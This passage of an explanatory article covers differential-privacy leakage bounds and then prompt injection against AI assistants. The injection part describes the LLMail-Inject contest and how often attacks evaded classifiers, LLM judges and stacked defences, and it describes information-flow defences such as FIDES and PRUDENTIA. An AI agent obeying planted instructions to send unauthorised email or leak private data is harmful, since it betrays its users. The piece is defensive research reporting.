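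β* ≥ 1 − erf( p√T / (√2 · σ) ) − approximation error

As before, p is the chance of using a given record at each step, T is the number of steps and σ sets the noise. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the main term as halving p or cutting T to a quarter.

Suppose a company wants attackers to be right at most 51% of the time (β* = 0.98) and plans to train for 5,000 steps. Ignoring the approximation error, the formula gives p ≈ 0.00035σ. With σ = 1 and 100,000 training records, the company could use about 35 records per step.

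The formula is approximate because the proof replaces a complicated mixture of bell curves with a single one. When Cherubin and colleagues compared the formula with a precise privacy accountant, the two differed by at most 0.01 for σ ≥ 1 and up to 50 passes through the data. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1.

One reason to bypass ε is that it covers every possible attack, while a company may be worried about only one. For example, revealing that someone took part in a census may not matter, but that person's race or age is sensitive. Converting ε into an attacker's success rate also loses precision. For one of the team's models, trained on US census records with an ε of about 0.5, the general conversion limits the success rate to 62%, while the direct bound limits it to 55%. The formula is also much faster to compute than a typical accountant, so developers can try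 different settings before training.

To compute the bound for attribute inference, the developer must also try every possible value of the sensitive attribute for each record used in a step and measure how much the gradient changes. The formula uses the largest change at each step. If changing someone's age barely affects the gradient, the model can reveal little about age. But if changing the age can reverse a gradient of the maximum length, the bound is no better than the one for membership, and the developer can't rule this out without examining the data and the model.

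The extra work gave better guarantees in both of the team's tests, assuming that the possible answers were equally likely:

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Highest success rate for attribute inference | Highest success rate for membership inference |
|---|---:|---:|
| US census records, age | 53% | 56% |
| Shopping records, one purchase | 51% | 57% |

Trying 73 possible ages made training much slower, though an approximate method reduced the slowdown by about a factor of ten. Publishing the attribute bound can also reveal whether a particular record was in the data, so the team advises keeping the bound secret if membership is sensitive too.

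Both bounds assume an attacker who knows all the other training records and sees every update during training. Someone who sees only the finished model should learn less, but the team tried and failed to prove a tighter bound for that case. The gap between the leakage measured in audits and the proven bounds may therefore come from weak attacks, loose bounds, or both.

### Adding a record is different from changing one

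An accountant can also compute a correct ε for the wrong guarantee. DP compares datasets that differ in one record, which can mean either that the record was added or removed, or that it was replaced with another. Most DP libraries use the add/remove version. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, showed that accounting this way can overstate how well a model protects the contents of a record.

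Suppose an attacker knows that Maria's medical record is in the training data and wants to know whether it lists diabetes or asthma. The two possible datasets both contain her record, so changing one into the other takes two add/remove steps, deleting one version and inserting the other. The factor that limits the attacker is therefore e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker choosing between two equally likely diagnoses could be right up to 88% of the time, compared with 73% if the factor were e^ε. With a fixed δ above zero, the ε for replacement can be more than double the add/remove value.

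In DP-SGD, removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, the maximum length of one record's gradient. Replacing a record can change the sum by as much as 2C, because the new gradient can be equally long and point in the opposite direction.

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether attackers could exploit this. They trained thousands of models, half with a target record and half with a canary in its place, and tried to tell the two groups apart. On an artificial dataset designed to make the difference as clear as possible, the attack revealed more leakage than the add/remove ε allowed. The leakage came close to the limit calculated for replacement but did not exceed it.

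The results on ordinary data depended on how much control the attacker had. When the attacker could insert gradients directly, as a participant in shared training might, leakage exceeded the add/remove limit for both CIFAR-10 and Purchase-100. When the attacker could change only a training record, leakage still exceeded the limit for an image model fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, provided that each training step used a large share of the data. A similar test on film-review sentences gave the same result. But changing a record did not push leakage past the limit for the Purchase-100 model, which the team trained from scratch.

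These audits required 2,500 training runs per repeat, so the team kept the models small. Training adjusted only 768 parameters in the image tests and 384 in the text tests. A large language model could leak a quite different amount, but the distinction between adding and replacing records applies to a model of any size. A developer who wants to protect diagnoses or other details should use the privacy accountant to calculate ε for replacement.

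### Do these attacks matter in practice?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that researchers have exaggerated the danger. In one example, Alice wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. She knows a few facts about him, such as his age and job, and finds that a matching record was in the data. Unless the data covers the whole population, the record may belong to someone else who fits the description, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers everyone, Alice already knows that Neil is in it. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone who matches his description earns about the same.

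Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote of attacks on classification models. None of the attacks was both reliable and practical against an accurate model that had not simply memorised its training data. Reconstructing records by testing guesses one by one is impractical unless there are few possibilities, and tests with random canaries can exaggerate the risk. He concludes that DP, which can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, may often be unnecessary.

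The argument is strongest when an attacker has only a vague description of someone, and weaker when the attacker has the exact text of an email, which is unlikely to match anyone else's. Attackers also don't always need certainty. An insurer that thinks a customer is probably in a cancer dataset might raise the customer's premium, even if the customer could plausibly deny being in it. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership alone can sometimes reveal a disease. He also accepts that fine-tuned language models, which much of Zanella-Béguelin's work concerns, are far more vulnerable to membership inference than models that have had only their initial training.

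Testing the worst case matters because averages hide the people most at risk. In the CIFAR-10 audit at ε = 10, the upper end of the interval was 0.17 for average records and 6.4 for the most exposed records. Much of the second interval is uncertainty, but the audit could not rule out serious leakage for those records.

Not every company needs a very small ε. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that training with a fairly large ε can defeat many practical attacks, and that insisting on a small one can make a model less useful for no benefit. They disagree with Domingo-Ferrer mainly about what to do in response. He would often leave out DP, whereas their methods let a developer choose a moderate ε and test how well it protects the most exposed records.

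## Can an AI assistant be protected from prompt injection?

Developers can try to detect planted instructions before an assistant acts on them, or they can restrict what the assistant can do after reading them. Most of Zanella-Béguelin's research on agents takes the second approach, but he also helped organise a public contest that tested the first.

### A contest to fool an email assistant

The contest, LLMail-Inject, ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Zanella-Béguelin was a co-organiser, though not one of the core organisers or an author of the resulting paper. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

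Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user, who then asked an AI assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about them. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants knew how the defences worked but could not see the assistant's replies.

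The organisers used five defences:

- Spotlighting marks text from outside and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft text classifier, looks for signs of injection in the wording.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether it has drifted from the user's task.
- An "LLM judge" is a language model with instructions to flag injections.
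- The final defence stacks the other four, so an attack has to get past all of them.

Some attacks gave the model direct instructions, some disguised them with unusual characters or formatting, and others read like ordinary requests from a colleague.

About 3,000 of the 371,000 first-phase submissions succeeded completely, fewer than 1%. Detectors caught another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked, about seven times as many. Evading the detectors also made attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to 19% of the detected attacks but only 4% of the undetected ones.

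The 1% figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because participants could keep trying. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model, 60% of the teams that attacked the text classifier eventually beat it, compared with 53% for spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for the stacked defences. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 failed attempts before beating the classifier and 506 before beating the judge. In the second phase, nobody beat the stacked defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had strengthened several defences at once by then, so it is unclear from the contest which change mattered most.

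Text classifiers have difficulty detecting prompt injection because genuine work emails also contain many instructions. When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the classifiers caught 60% to 68% of them, the judge caught 99.4%, and a combination of detectors caught 99.8%.

The team also replayed attacks on models that the contest had not used. The attacks triggered an unauthorised tool call 58% of the time with GPT-4o, 47% with GPT-5 mini and about 23% with GPT-5. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% on earlier benchmarks. These rates are not comparable with the contest's 1%, because attacks in the contest also had to get past the defences.

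More recent models did better. Of 500 new attacks that GPT-5.4 generated from patterns in the contest data, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. But nobody refined those attacks after they failed, as a real attacker would. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) let an automated attacker revise its emails repeatedly. The attacker got an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send unauthorised email in 96.7% of cases, compared with less than 1% for unrevised emails.

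### Limiting what a deceived model can do

*The Price of Intelligence* advised planning for attacks that get through, and information-flow control (IFC) is one way to do that. The method is decades older than language models. Zanella-Béguelin and his colleagues applied it to machine learning in a 2023 paper, *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, and later to agents.

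Their main system for agents is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES is ordinary software that sits between a language model and its tools. It gives each piece of data a trust label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it.

When the agent combines data, FIDES also combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, combining a document that A, B and C may read with one that B, C and D may read produces text that only B and C may read.

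Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about putting the method into products, gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his unread email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another, from Marco, asks about those figures, which he is not yet allowed to see. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software stops it from replying to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the agent could send the reply.

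Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow policy limits what an attacker can steal, but it does not stop the attacker from hijacking the agent. The trusted-action policy does. A developer can require a message to satisfy both policies, or allow it if it satisfies either one. If either is enough, a user can deliberately share a private file with someone new, but a planted instruction cannot make the agent do so.

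These guarantees cover direct copying of data, but some indirect leaks remain. Suppose an agent emails an accountant only when a secret bank balance falls below a certain level. Anyone who can see whether the email was sent learns something about the balance, even if the message never mentions it. Blocking every such leak would stop the agent from doing almost anything visible after reading a secret, so Costa and colleagues chose not to try.

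FIDES also assumes that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not protect against jailbreaks or poisoned tools, whose descriptions contain malicious instructions.

### How FIDES hides text from the model

Under cautious labelling, once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it produces is labelled untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential action for the rest of the task. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zanella-Béguelin and nine colleagues, offered a partial solution to this problem. Their method finds the pieces of text that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those pieces alone. The new response is about as useful, and its label can be less restrictive because it depends on fewer sources.

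FIDES instead keeps untrusted text away from the main model. When a tool returns an untrusted email, the software stores it in a variable, and the model receives only the variable's name. The model can still use that name in a tool call, so it can forward three emails to a colleague at the user's request without reading them.

For tasks that require reading, the main model can send a question to an isolated model that has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023. FIDES stores the isolated model's answer in another variable and can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

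Suppose the user says: "Read my three latest emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." An ordinary agent reads the emails itself, so an instruction hidden in one of them could make it do something else entirely. FIDES can handle the request in five steps:

1. The main model calls the email tool, and the software hides the three messages in a variable.
2. The main model asks the isolated model whether any message requests a meeting. The software accepts only yes or no.
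3. The main model looks at the answer and stops if it is no.
4. If the answer is yes, the main model asks the isolated model for the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The software hides these details in another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing what it contains.

An attacker can still get a fake meeting into the calendar, but cannot turn the request into a bank transfer. The yes-or-no answer still counts as untrusted, so the developer has to relax the trusted-action policy to allow it. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable because one word leaves almost no room for a malicious instruction.

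A one-word answer can still do a lot of harm if the question is important enough. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of asking whether a draft is approved for release outside the company. A false "yes" could expose a confidential document. A developer therefore has to consider what the answer will decide as well as how long it can be.

Isolation does not make the answers accurate. A planted instruction could make the isolated model return an empty or misleading summary, which FIDES would deliver to the user. A stricter policy could block any message with untrusted content, but then the agent could not send summaries of outside email.

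### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each task with planted instructions written using knowledge of the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The policy checks therefore provide the guarantee, while the hidden variables let the agent complete more tasks under those checks.

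These counts leave out cases that the benchmark recorded as successful attacks but the team judged harmless or permitted by the policies. The team had also labelled as untrusted every data field the benchmark uses for an attack. The zero is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its data correctly without knowing where attacks will come from.

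The cost in completed tasks, measured without any attack, varied widely between settings:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both agents had the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the basic agent 42%. Without defenses, the basic agent completed 84%.

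The policies are supposed to cause some of these failures. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an injection works. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variables or failed to use the isolated model. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, used the system better. With o1, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over a basic agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

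### Asking people for fewer approvals

When a policy blocks an agent's action, the agent can ask the user for approval. Many commercial agents already ask before every consequential action, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Zanella-Béguelin and his co-authors therefore argue that researchers should also measure how often a secure agent has to interrupt its user.

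Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and uses the same policy checks. It reduces interruptions in three ways. The model can see the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that the software would block. Before revealing hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs the text and what it will do next. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes the data's label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

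In tasks the agent completed, Kolluri and colleagues counted each tool call that failed a policy check and each request for endorsement as one approval. They ran these tests without real users or attacks, and assumed that a person would approve every request in a successful task.

| AgentDojo results | Tasks completed | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic agent, o4-mini | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% |
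| FIDES, o4-mini | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% |
| PRUDENTIA, o4-mini | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% |
| FIDES, GPT-5 | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA, GPT-5 | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The basic agent in the table asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks. The improvement was much larger with GPT-5. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 compared with 7.8) but also completed more tasks. The approach seems to depend on a model that can take the rules into account when it plans.

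PRUDENTIA also costs more to run than FIDES. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES. The team had not tried to reduce these costs.

In a separate test on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, planted text hijacked the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA resisted every attack and needed no approvals. The tasks suited it because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading untrusted text.

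Endorsement interrupts the user less often, but each decision has larger consequences. Wrongly approving an action allows only that action, whereas wrongly endorsing an email lets the agent trust any instruction hidden in it and take actions that depend on that trust without further approval. Experiments with real people would be needed to show whether they make fewer mistakes with ten small decisions or one large one.

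### When an instruction might be genuine

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise a more basic objection to separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If that is true, a useful agent should process the refund. An agent that ignores all outside claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is real, and in the other, an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both, so it carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. Lowering either error rate raises the other by the same amount.

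The agent can avoid this trade-off by checking the claim, such as by verifying a digital signature, consulting company records or asking the user. The proof does not show that an unverifiable claim will always arise, so the paper's title is stronger than its argument. The proof also does not break FIDES's guarantee. FIDES can refuse the refund or ask the user, giving up some usefulness or independence for security. The objection is most serious for agents that must handle emailed requests without supervision.

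Other researchers are looking for ways to give agents more freedom within enforced rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, for example, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the model write programs, which run only if an automatic check finds that they comply with the policy.

### From research to Microsoft's products

In May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

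Microsoft also describes experimental support for IFC in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a text terminal, and names Köpf and Zanella-Béguelin as the project's leads. In the attack that motivates the work, a stranger posts a request in a public code repository. An agent working for someone with access to a private repository reads the request, copies the private material and publishes it as a comment. With IFC, the software detects that the agent has read both untrusted and private data, and blocks the public comment. The assistant does not yet check every tool.

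In practice, the labels may be harder to get right than the checks. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make "untrusted" the default. GitHub labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which would include malicious text that an employee had pasted in from elsewhere. Labels can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a policy based on a tool's old description can miss a leak if the tool starts forwarding data to an outside company.
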